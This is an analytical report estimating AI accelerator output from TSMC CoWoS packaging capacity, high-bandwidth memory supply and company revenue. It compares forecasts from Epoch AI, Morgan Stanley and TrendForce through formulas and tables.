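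The 2027 figures are less certain for the same reason. When the July report appeared, TSMC had not yet divided its next equipment orders among suppliers. The equipment makers gave about 200,000 wafers per month as a minimum target, and optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), relaying TechNews, also gave 260,000, but for 2028. If capacity was 10,000 in 2022, both 200,000 and 260,000 in 2027 fit TSMC's forecast of more than 80% annual growth. KGI's 170,000 implies 76%, slightly too low to fit the forecast unless the 2022 figure is too high.

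Reports from autumn 2026 contain more about CoWoS scarcity than about wafer counts. *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware, late October 2026) reports that TSMC may raise prices by up to 20%, which the company had not confirmed, and that equipment lead times were eight months.

### From a monthly rate to a year's wafers

These are all rates at a single date. To get a year's total from them, an analyst has to assume how capacity grew between one year-end and the next. The simplest assumption is a steady ramp:

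wafers in the year = 12 × (rate at start + rate at end) ÷ 2

With midpoints of 37,500 at the start of 2025 and 70,000 at the end, the average is 53,750 wafers per month and the total is 645,000. (The range of 580,000 to 625,000 given earlier is lower because it allows for the eight-week lag between packaging and shipment.)

The table below compares this method with multiplying the year-end monthly rate by twelve, using rates of 130,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 and 200,000 at the end of 2027.

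| Year | Rate at start | Rate at end | Total from steady ramp | Year-end rate × 12 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14,500 | 37,500 | 312,000 | 450,000 | 44% |
| 2025 | 37,500 | 70,000 | 645,000 | 840,000 | 30% |
| 2026 | 70,000 | 130,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,560,000 | 30% |
| 2027 | 130,000 | 200,000 | 1,980,000 | 2,400,000 | 21% |

*台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026) multiplies the end-of-2026 rate of 120,000 wafers per month by 12 to get about 1.44 million a year. A steady ramp from 70,000 to 120,000 wafers per month over the year would produce 1.14 million.

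The steady ramp is also a guess. If capacity had stayed at 37,500 wafers a month until the middle of 2025 and then climbed to 70,000 by the end of the year, the year's total would have been about 548,000. If it had reached 70,000 by midyear and stayed there, the total would have been about 743,000. Outside forecasts give some support to the middle of that range. Baystreet's *NVIDIA 2025 GPU unit forecast raised at Mizuho* gives Mizuho's forecast for TSMC's 2025 capacity as more than 650,000 wafers. Institutional investors cited by TrendForce expected about 1.3 million wafers in 2026 and about 2 million in 2027, also close to the steady-ramp totals.

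The number of wafers produced in a year also depends on when TSMC reaches a given monthly rate. If TSMC reaches 260,000 wafers per month at the end of 2027, a steady ramp from 130,000 at the start of that year gives 2.34 million wafers in 2027. If the same ramp takes until the end of 2028, the 2027 total is 1.95 million. Forecasters who agree on 260,000 could therefore differ by 20% on how many wafers are available in 2027.

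An out-of-date year-end figure has a similar effect. Epoch AI still lists 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. This doesn't affect its published estimates, which stop at the end of 2025. But extending them through 2026 using the midpoint of that range would give 1.02 million wafers for the year, 15% fewer than using 130,000 a month.

TSMC may also leave some of its capacity unused. In August 2025, Chen and Chen relayed reports that TSMC was using only 60% of its CoWoS capacity. Supply chain insiders suggested that capacity had grown faster than demand or that Nvidia and other customers had temporarily cut their orders. Running at 60% of capacity for the whole year would have reduced the 2025 total from 645,000 wafers to 387,000.

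That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding, based on chip sales, that four designers used over 90% of the year's CoWoS capacity. Both could be true if the dip lasted only one quarter, because it would then have lowered the year's total by only about 10%. The 60% figure may also have been wrong.

### Who gets the wafers

Morgan Stanley's forecast of demand by customer, as Wallstreetcn reports it, is the most detailed public allocation.

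| Customer | 2026 (thousand wafers) | 2027 (thousand wafers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 1,222 |
| Broadcom | 300 | 484 |
| AMD | 130 | 530 |
| Amazon (Annapurna and Alchip) | 88 | 126 |
| MediaTek | 40 | 180 |
| Marvell | 17 | 64 |
| GUC | 14 | 60 |
| Xilinx (owned by AMD) | 10 | 10 |
| Cisco | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 1,384 | 2,682 |

Wallstreetcn gives Nvidia's 2027 demand as 1.2 million wafers. The table uses 1.222 million because the article also gives an increase of 442,000 over 2026, and the customers' figures add up to the stated total only if Nvidia's is 1.222 million.

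Demand means the wafers customers would use if they could get them, while a booking is capacity a customer has reserved. *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, by Chen and Chen, cites equipment suppliers on Nvidia's bookings. Press reports put the 2026 booking at 800,000 to 850,000 wafers, somewhat more than the 780,000 in Morgan Stanley's table. The two figures are compatible, since a customer that fears a shortage has reason to reserve more than it expects to use. But an analyst who converts the booking into accelerators assumes that Nvidia will use all of it and that TSMC will build the capacity in time.

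The same caution applies to the whole table. Demand of 1.38 million wafers in 2026 exceeds the 1.2 million that TSMC could process with a steady ramp. Other firms have to package the difference, or some customers will get less than they want. TSMC also changes its allocations during the year. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was adjusting them as major customers' orders changed.

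Several of the customers in the table design chips for other companies. Google isn't listed because wafers for its TPUs appear under Broadcom and MediaTek, so adding a separate estimate for Google would count those wafers twice. MediaTek's 180,000 wafers in 2027 are mainly for 3.6 million TPU v8t chips, according to a supplier quoted by Wallstreetcn. Broadcom's wafers also carry network chips, so treating all of them as TPU wafers would overstate Google's output.

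Amazon's wafers are also hard to track. Epoch AI names both Marvell and Alchip as outside partners on Trainium and assigns all the Trainium wafers to Amazon. Marvell's share of CoWoS demand is 8% in SEMI Vision's 2025 forecast and 1% in Morgan Stanley's 2026 table, while the combined share of Amazon and Alchip is 3% in the first and 6% in the second. Some of that change may come from Amazon shifting work between design partners, so neither share alone is a good guide to Trainium production.

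Nvidia's share of CoWoS wafers is 63% in SEMI Vision's forecast for 2025, then 56% for 2026 and 46% for 2027 in Morgan Stanley's. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) describes this fall as a change in how TSMC divides its capacity. But AMD relies mainly on other packaging firms for its Venice CPU, which accounts for 50,000 of AMD's wafers in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027. If those wafers are excluded, Nvidia's share falls from 58% in 2026 to 51% in 2027. Its share at TSMC may therefore fall less than the table suggests.

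### CoWoS work outside TSMC

The main outside firms are Taiwan's ASE, which also owns SPIL, and the American company Amkor. In March 2026, TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC was sending them selected products, mostly with simpler wiring layers, and that large customers were also developing their own second sources. According to the report, ASE's capacity was expected to more than triple, to between 20,000 and 25,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. Wallstreetcn gives a higher figure of 30,000 for ASE and SPIL, rising to 50,000 a year later, and puts Amkor at 20,000, rising to 30,000.

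Adding these figures to TSMC's can count the same wafer twice, because one firm can attach the dies and memory to the interposers (the chip-on-wafer stage) and another can mount the results on their bases (the on-substrate stage). If ASE does both stages, its wafers are additional, but if it does only the second, TSMC has already counted them. TrendForce reported that outside firms had begun moving into the harder chip-on-wafer stage, so their capacity probably includes both additional wafers and wafers that TSMC has already counted.

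Suppose TSMC can process 130,000 wafers per month and the outside firms 50,000. If the outside firms do both stages for all of their wafers, the industry's capacity is 180,000. If TSMC has already done the first stage on 20,000 of those 50,000, the total is 160,000, because those wafers would otherwise be counted twice. UBS estimates that the whole industry's capacity will be 160,000 at the end of 2026, though the bank may have lower figures for TSMC or the outside firms. TrendForce reported that the total could approach 200,000, based on 120,000–140,000 wafers at TSMC plus 50,000–60,000 at the outside firms.

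Counting capacity outside TSMC can turn the projected 2027 shortage into a small surplus. Wallstreetcn cites an unnamed institution's forecast that supply will fall short by about 700,000 wafers, or more than 30%. Subtracting TSMC's steady-ramp total of 1.98 million from Morgan Stanley's demand forecast of 2.68 million gives almost exactly that shortfall. But the demand figure includes wafers that AMD will send elsewhere. If outside capacity rises steadily from 50,000 to 80,000 wafers per month, it adds 780,000 over the year and brings total supply to 2.76 million, slightly more than demand, provided none of those wafers are double-counted.

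UBS's figures also nearly balance. The bank expects industry capacity to rise from 160,000 to 250,000 wafers per month during 2027, which would yield 2.46 million wafers for the year if the ramp is steady. It puts demand at 2.475 million. Wallstreetcn compares 89% growth in demand with 56% growth in capacity and concludes that demand is outpacing capacity. However, the demand percentage compares yearly totals and the capacity percentage compares year-end rates, so the difference between them doesn't measure the shortage.

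Outside firms probably have a smaller share of accelerators than of wafers. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (November 2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with 85.8% using TSMC's packaging. That leaves about 3.7 million, or 14%, for everyone else. In the calculation above, the outside firms would have 28% of the wafers, but AMD's Venice CPUs could take up to a third of that share.

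## How does the supply of high-bandwidth memory limit the count?

Memory sets its own upper limit on the number of accelerators, however many CoWoS wafers TSMC has:

accelerators = usable gigabytes × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per accelerator

Usable gigabytes are those in stacks that passed their final tests and reached the packaging line. At a 95% packaging yield, 100 million usable gigabytes are enough for 1.19 million H100s, 495,000 B200s or 330,000 B300s.

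| Accelerator | Stacks | Gigabytes per stack | Gigabytes per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | 24 | 141 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 36 | 288 |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 8 | 36 | 288 |
| Google TPU v7p | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| Google TPU v8t | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| Google TPU v8i | 8 | 36 | 288 |
| AMD MI350 | 8 | 36 | 288 |
| AMD MI400 | 12 | 36 | 432 |

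Epoch AI gives the capacities of the first four chips, and 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, gives Rubin's. The TPU capacities are inferred. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) reports that custom AI chips are moving from 96 or 192 gigabytes to 216 or 288, but it doesn't specify which chips have which capacity. Capacities calculated from the stack counts in Morgan Stanley's packaging table match three of those four numbers. The AMD rows assume 36-gigabyte stacks, like the B300's.

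The H200's six stacks hold 144 gigabytes, so each one takes slightly more from the world's supply than its advertised 141.

### From wafers to stacks

HBM starts as wafers of DRAM, the memory that servers and phones also use. The manufacturer cuts the wafers into dies and stacks the working ones on a base die. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) connect the layers.

stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ layers per stack

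The example below starts with 10,000 wafers and uses invented yields. About 500 dies measuring 11 × 11 mm fit on each wafer, by the same approximation as for interposers. An 80% die yield leaves 400 good dies per wafer. Each die holds 3 gigabytes, as in the B200 and B300. Each layer has a 99% chance of bonding properly, and one bad layer ruins the stack.

| | 8-high stacks | 12-high stacks |
|---|---|---|
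| Good dies | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Stacks started | 500,000 | 333,333 |
| Stacking yield | 92.3% | 88.6% |
| Good stacks | 461,400 | 295,500 |
| Usable gigabytes | 11.1 million | 10.6 million |
| Accelerators with eight stacks, at 95% packaging yield | 54,800 | 35,100 |

The same wafers support 56% more accelerators with 8-high stacks. Nearly all of the difference comes from using 64 memory dies per accelerator instead of 96. The better stacking yield of the shorter stacks adds 4%. If each layer had a 98% chance of bonding, the advantage would grow to 63%, because poor bonding lowers the yield of taller stacks more.

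Shorter stacks need more base dies for the same number of gigabytes. According to *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026), SK Hynix made its own base dies through the HBM3E generation but uses TSMC's logic process for the newer HBM4. A count based only on DRAM wafers would miss a shortage of base dies.

HBM wafers started late in one year go into accelerators finished the next. In a comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's production, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of an HBM wafer to a finished accelerator. With that delay, accelerators finished in 2026 would use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If wafer starts grow by 40% a year, an analyst who counts wafers started in calendar year 2026 instead will overestimate that year's output by about 15%.

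Memory makers can also move wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM to take 22% of the three suppliers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but provide only 9% of their bits, so an HBM wafer yields about a third as many bits as an ordinary one. It expects HBM's share of wafers to reach 30% at the end of 2027. A Samsung executive quoted in 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026) gave similar proportions, about 20% rising to nearly 30%. These shares depend on prices. TrendForce calculates that a wafer of server memory has brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026, which gives suppliers a reason to hold wafers back from HBM unless its price rises.

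### Gigabits, stacks and dollars

Bit shipments are the most useful measure of HBM supply because the formula uses gigabytes. TrendForce usually quotes shipments in gigabits, and there are eight gigabits in a gigabyte.

A stack count is less useful when the size of the stacks is unknown. A million 16-gigabyte stacks would equip 200,000 H100s, and a million 36-gigabyte stacks would equip 125,000 B300s, both before packaging losses. In the wafer example, switching from 12-high to 8-high stacks raised the stack count by 56% but total memory capacity by only 4%.

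Dollar figures are the easiest to find, but the price used to convert them into a quantity of memory can greatly change the result. The brokerage Sinolink Securities, quoted by 金融界, put spot prices for HBM at four to five times the price under long-term contracts. It also estimated that Samsung had committed about 70% of its HBM capacity through 2031 to such contracts. An analyst who divided contract revenue by the spot price would count only a quarter to a fifth of the memory actually sold.

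### From one supplier's revenue to the whole market

Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars to match Micron's annual totals of $18 billion and $35 billion. Goldman Sachs's estimate for 2025 was close, at $36 billion. To divide the years into quarters, Epoch AI uses individual suppliers' results:

global HBM revenue = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share

The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint. Micron disclosed HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion for its fiscal fourth quarter of 2025. A 21% share implies a total market of about $9.5 billion, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of that year, while a 19% share would imply $10.5 billion. A two-point error matters less for a larger supplier such as SK Hynix, but SK Hynix's HBM revenue has to be calculated from its DRAM revenue. Epoch AI multiplies SK Hynix's total DRAM revenue by the HBM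 percentages the company gave, which were about 30% for the third quarter of 2024 and 40% for the fourth.

The estimated market for high-bandwidth memory grows from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, with a dip in early 2025. The quarters add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025, close to Micron's totals. This checks only the annual sums, and Epoch AI has less confidence in any single quarter.

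The method also requires a supplier's share of revenue, but many published shares are of shipments. Counterpoint expects SK Hynix to have 39% of HBM shipments in 2027. If its average price that year were $3.20 per gigabit and the market's were $3.84, its share of revenue would be 32.5%, and dividing its revenue by 39% would underestimate the market's revenue by 17%. Such a price gap is possible, since 권 reports that in October 2026 Samsung was negotiating HBM4 prices of around $4 to nearly $5 per gigabit, while some of SK Hynix's were in the low $3 range.

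### Rising prices and rising volume

Estimates of HBM volume for 2026 agree fairly well. I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* reports a TrendForce forecast of more than 30 billion gigabits, or 3.75 billion gigabytes. Sinolink forecast a $54.6 billion market for 2026. TrendForce's average price for the year was $1.74 per gigabit in 권's October report and $1.67 in November, according to Sean's (2026) *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. Dividing Sinolink's revenue forecast by those prices gives a slightly higher volume of 3.9 billion to 4.1 billion gigabytes. The two results aren't fully independent, because TrendForce supplied both the volume forecast and the prices.

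The growth rate is less certain, because forecasters disagreed about whether prices would rise or fall in 2026. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that Nvidia began negotiating 2026 purchases in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and obtained low early prices. Larger orders later pushed prices up. In January 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected HBM prices to rise, though much less than those of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* instead forecasts a dip in the average price in 2026.

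Revenue grew by 56%, from $35 billion to $54.6 billion. If the average price fell by 8%, volume grew by 70%, and if the price rose by 5%, volume grew by 49%. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) forecast growth of more than 70% in HBM use, which is consistent with the 8% fall in price.

The same conversion could greatly overstate the 2027 supply if it used 2026 prices. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte. Its *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that bit shipments will grow by only 50% to 60%. Together, these forecasts imply that HBM revenue will rise from $54.6 billion to between $180 billion and $195 billion. That revenue would buy around 14 billion gigabytes at 2026 prices, but the forecasts imply shipments of only 6.1 billion to 6.5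 billion. An analyst who used 2026 prices would therefore estimate more than twice as many accelerators as the memory could support.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI infers from quarterly figures that the main bottleneck moved from packaging to memory. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. As TSMC added capacity, their share fell to 83% in the second quarter and was 84% at the end of the year. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 85% in early 2025 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

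Two changes drove the increase in HBM use. Nvidia moved from the H100 and H200 to chips with much more memory, and its HBM use nearly tripled in 2025 while the market doubled. US export controls also sharply reduced purchases by Chinese companies, whose stockpiling accounted for much of the rest of the market in late 2024.

These shares measure how concentrated demand was, which is not quite the same as how scarce the components were. Other buyers took the 36% of HBM that the four designers did not buy in late 2024. The 16% of CoWoS capacity that the four did not use in late 2025 may have been partly spare and partly used for other companies' chips. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year, which strengthens the case for a memory shortage.

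The HBM shares also depend on the assumed price. Epoch AI converts the gigabytes in each chip to dollars before dividing by the size of the market, so if the true average price in late 2025 was 10% below its assumption, the four companies' share was 87% rather than 97%. The final-quarter share is particularly uncertain because Epoch AI assigns most of Nvidia's year-end inventory to that quarter. For 2025 as a whole, however, TrendForce estimates the four companies' share of HBM by value at 95%, higher than Epoch AI's 90%.

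Nvidia held roughly $1.4 billion of HBM in January 2026, which is consistent with a shortage because it was only about two weeks' supply at the company's late-2025 rate of use. The estimate starts from Nvidia's $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of the company's inventory to GPUs and assumes that about half of the GPU raw materials were HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that HBM would equip about 310,000 B300s after packaging losses. A count based on HBM sales would include those accelerators before TSMC had made them.

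### Is memory still the limit?

Memory remained scarce in 2026, but it was probably not the only constraint, since C.C. Wei said in July that packaging was tight. A rough calculation suggests that Nvidia would not have enough memory to reach the highest packaging-based count. Morgan Stanley's CoWoS table puts Nvidia's 2026 total at 9.6 million accelerators. If the wafers not used for B300s carry only H200s and Rubins, about two million of the total are H200s, which have half the memory of the others. All 9.6 million accelerators would need about 2.6 billion gigabytes, or around 65% of the year's supply.

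Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the HBM supply, which would be enough for 6.9 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each if the total is 4 billion gigabytes. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts from memory wafers and includes the five-month lag, is 5.9 million. A 65% share for Nvidia isn't impossible, but TrendForce gives Google 22% of HBM demand in 2026, which would leave only 13% for AMD, Amazon and everyone else. AMD and Amazon together had about 13% in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and 18% by TrendForce's.

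Actual yields are probably worse than those in the wafer example. Counterpoint expects Samsung and SK Hynix to ship 79% of HBM in 2026. At the example's yields, their share of 4 billion gigabytes would take about 240,000 wafers per month, but TrendForce puts their combined stacking capacity at 380,000 before next year's expansion. Growth in capacity during 2026 could explain some of the difference.

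Sean concludes that memory will be the tighter constraint in 2027, because TrendForce expects packaging capacity to grow by 83%, from 150,000 to 275,000 wafers per month, while Samsung's and SK Hynix's stacking capacity grows by 42%, to 540,000. But output also depends on how many accelerators fit on each packaging wafer. Morgan Stanley counts 14 B300s per wafer but only eight Rubins, so if all packaging moved from B300s to Rubins, 83% more wafers would support just 5% more accelerators. Both chips have 288 gigabytes of memory, so 42% more memory would support 42% more of either. The actual change in product mix will be less extreme, but packaging could still be as tight as memory.

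### Less memory in each accelerator

Designers can get more accelerators from the same supply of memory by putting less in each one, and they have a growing financial incentive to do so. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on accelerator components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia originally announced up to a terabyte of memory for Rubin Ultra, which it plans to release in the second half of 2027. In June 2026, TrendForce expected 384 gigabytes. By August, Nvidia was testing samples with 192 and 256 gigabytes, according to a report in The Information relayed by 권. TrendForce attributed the change to the DRAM shortage and to doubts about when 12-high stacks of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, would be ready. In September, Nvidia was leaning toward 8-high stacks, according to *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang,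 2026).

The table below shows how many accelerators a billion usable gigabytes would support at each capacity, with a 95% packaging yield.

| Gigabytes per accelerator | Example | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Rubin Ultra as announced | 0.95 million |
| 384 | Rubin Ultra as expected in June 2026 | 2.47 million |
| 288 | Rubin | 3.30 million |
| 256 | Rubin Ultra sample | 3.71 million |
| 192 | Rubin Ultra sample | 4.95 million |

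Some of the fall from a terabyte may reflect a smaller package. A version with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory would have about 250 gigabytes per die. A version with two dies and 384 gigabytes would have 192 per die, so memory would fall much less relative to computing power than it would in total. A two-die version with only 192 gigabytes in total would have 96 per die, compared with 144 for the current Rubin.

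Like Nvidia, several cloud companies are evaluating less memory for their own chips, according to TrendForce, which expects 8-high HBM4 stacks to overtake 12-high ones in the second half of 2027. TrendForce estimates that 8-high stacks will cost 10% to 20% more per gigabyte, because each base die serves fewer memory dies (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). An analyst who converts revenue from 8-high stacks at the 12-high price would overestimate the gigabytes by the same percentage.

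TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 imply that memory per accelerator will stop rising. TrendForce expects AI chip shipments to grow by 54%, about as fast as shipments of high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits.

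## Do company accounts agree with the component estimates?

Company accounts and component estimates mostly agree over a full year, to within 10% or 20%, but they agree less well for a single quarter or product. Comparing them takes some work because company accounts record sales in dollars, while component data record parts that factories use weeks or months before the sale.

### From revenue to units

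For a company that sells several products, a top-down estimate first has to divide the revenue among them:

units = accelerator revenue × product's share ÷ average price

Only the revenue figures come directly from company accounts. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with data center computing revenue, which excludes networking and was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It assumes 95% to 99% of this came from hardware, divides the revenue among products using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and takes prices from press reports and analysts.

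The quarter to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia disclosed an unusual amount about it. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion. Epoch AI puts that at about 13% of computing revenue, so computing revenue was around $35 billion. Nvidia said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of it, which leaves about 17% for the H100 and H200. The table below uses the geometric mean of each of Epoch AI's price ranges and ignores software revenue.

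| Product | Revenue | Price range | Units at the mean price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.5 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 660,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 400,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 230,000 |
| Total | $35.0 billion | | 1,290,000 |

The H20 brought in 13% of the revenue but made up nearly a third of the units. Dividing the whole $35 billion by the Blackwell price would give 940,000 accelerators, which is 27% too few.

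Blackwell prices are uncertain partly because Nvidia sells most of these chips in racks of 72. Estimated rack prices range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per accelerator. But some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that assemble the servers.

Rubin now presents the same difficulty. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) covers the quarter to October 2026, the first with large Rubin sales. At a hypothetical price of $50,000 per accelerator, $20 billion would mean 400,000 Rubins. At $70,000, also hypothetical, it would mean about 290,000. A new product's price could easily be that uncertain.

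### Nvidia's own counts

Jensen Huang's unit totals are the main reference point for the Nvidia estimates. Through October 2025, excluding China, he counted four million Hoppers, which had brought in $100 billion, and three million Blackwells. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

Epoch AI chose its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's count, which weakens the Hopper result as a test. Huang's figures imply an average of $25,000 per chip. But Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which would mean five million chips at that price. It therefore raised its price assumptions for 2024 and 2025.

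Epoch AI made no such adjustment for Blackwell, and its Blackwell count is 15% too low. At its mean prices, 2.54 million Blackwells represent about $100 billion in revenue, or $39,000 each. If both the revenue and Huang's count are right, the average price was closer to $33,000.

Some Blackwell revenue may also have been counted as Hopper revenue by mistake. The 300,000 extra Hoppers are worth roughly $8 billion. Moving it to Blackwell would correct the Hopper count but add only about 200,000 of the 460,000 missing Blackwells. Lower prices would have to explain the rest, perhaps because Nvidia sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than Epoch AI assumes.

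### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD's accounts don't separate accelerators from server processors, but the company has said that its accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. If they were all MI300Xs, sold within Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $15,000 each, $5 billion would correspond to between 330,000 and 500,000 chips. For 2025, the accelerator revenue itself has to be estimated. Epoch AI attributes 40% to 53% of AMD's third-quarter data center revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, to accelerators.

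Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so the estimate starts with Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2025. Roughly 65% came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI attributes about 90% of that to Google, or nearly $12 billion. That would buy 2.9 million of the cheaper v6e chips at $4,100 each, or one million v7s at $12,000. The count therefore depends heavily on how many of each version Google bought, and little about that is public.

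The TPU prices are themselves estimates. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and $14,300 at 65%, the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

Amazon keeps its Trainium chips, so we can't estimate how many it has by dividing sales revenue by price. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2s. It used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large sites held about a million, then assumed what share of Amazon's total that was. A month later, Amazon gave its total as 1.4 million, so Epoch's estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8.

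Morgan Stanley had made a better estimate from packaging data, using CoWoS allocations to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2s for 2025. Epoch AI now assigns about 300,000 of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s to 2024, which leaves 1.1 million for 2025, matching the forecast.

### A component model that starts from sales

Epoch AI calculates its component figures, in wafers and dollars of memory, from accelerator sales rather than from the bottom up, and compares them with the world's supply only at the end. It derived its figure of 377,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2025 from its count of Nvidia's accelerators, so the wafer figure can't confirm that count.

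The supply figures come from other evidence, so the last step tests whether the estimates are consistent. If the accelerators in the sales data had needed more memory or packaging than the world produced, at least one estimate would be wrong. Epoch AI repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different values for prices, yields and other uncertain inputs. For 2025 as a whole, the four designers' needs exceed the supply of CoWoS in almost none of the runs and the supply of HBM in about 5%.

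This test is much better at detecting overcounts than undercounts. If Epoch AI had missed half a million accelerators, their parts would appear under "Other", along with unused capacity and purchases by other companies. Banks' estimates of each designer's CoWoS use can help detect such an undercount.

For Google, the comparison can also hide an error in Epoch AI's memory price. If that price is too high, Epoch AI will overestimate the price of a TPU and so undercount TPUs. But it will also overvalue the memory in each TPU, and because it measures HBM supply in dollars, the two errors partly cancel out.

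### When the parts were used

To compare sales with supplies, an analyst has to move each sale back to when the factories used the parts. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before the sale. It dates wafers from completion because TSMC's revenue records finished wafers, and packaging from its start because a chip uses packaging capacity for as long as it is on the line.

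If sales are even across a 13-week quarter, the chips sold in the first 10 weeks used logic wafers from the previous quarter, so Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the logic, or 77%, to that quarter. The same reasoning would put 8/13 of the packaging, or 62%, in the previous quarter, but Epoch AI uses a simpler split of two-thirds in the previous quarter and one-third in the current one. It splits memory the same way as packaging because the stacks have to be ready when packaging begins.

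Trainium2 shows the effect. The quarterly figures that Epoch AI uses for 2025 are 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 chips, and it projects 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. For the last quarter of 2025:

chips packaged = ⅓ × 335,000 + ⅔ × 390,000 = 372,000

Over the whole year, TSMC would have packaged 1,205,000 chips, 11% more than the 1,085,000 Amazon received, because production exceeds deliveries whenever output is growing. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.1 million was for production, so it should be compared with the 1.2 million figure, and it was about 9% too low.

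This correction requires a sales figure for the quarter after the period ends. Epoch AI projects this figure at 390,000, plus or minus 30%. A 30% error would change the 2025 packaging total by about 6%.

The lag is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 8 to 14 weeks for logic. Epoch AI's FAQ uses 12 weeks instead of 10, which would put 92% of the logic in the previous quarter instead of 77%. For Trainium2, this would raise the 2025 logic total by only 2%, because most of the affected wafers would move between quarters of the same year.

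### Chips and parts in stock

An analyst also has to correct for changes in stock:

units produced = units sold + closing stock − opening stock

Nvidia's reported inventory more than doubled, from $10.1 billion in January 2025 to $21.4 billion in January 2026. Nearly $5 billion of the increase came in a single quarter, when inventory rose from $15.0 billion to $19.8 billion, according to the November 2025 company commentary on Boardroom Alpha.

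Nvidia's accounts divide inventory into three categories, and the products in each have used different inputs. Nvidia doesn't say which products are in each category, so the last three columns give Epoch AI's assumptions for accelerators.

| Category | Nvidia, January 2026 | Logic used | HBM used | CoWoS used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | No | Bought but not attached | No |
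| Work in process | $8.8 billion | Yes | In about 70% of units | In about 70% of units |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Work in process begins when Nvidia receives the logic dies. The dies spend one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final tests. More than two-thirds of the time is therefore after packaging begins, which is the basis for the 70% figure.

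Accounts value inventory at cost, so converting these balances into chips means dividing by the manufacturing cost per chip. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so $1 billion of finished B200s is about 156,000 chips. Dividing by a selling price of $37,000 instead would give only about 27,000.

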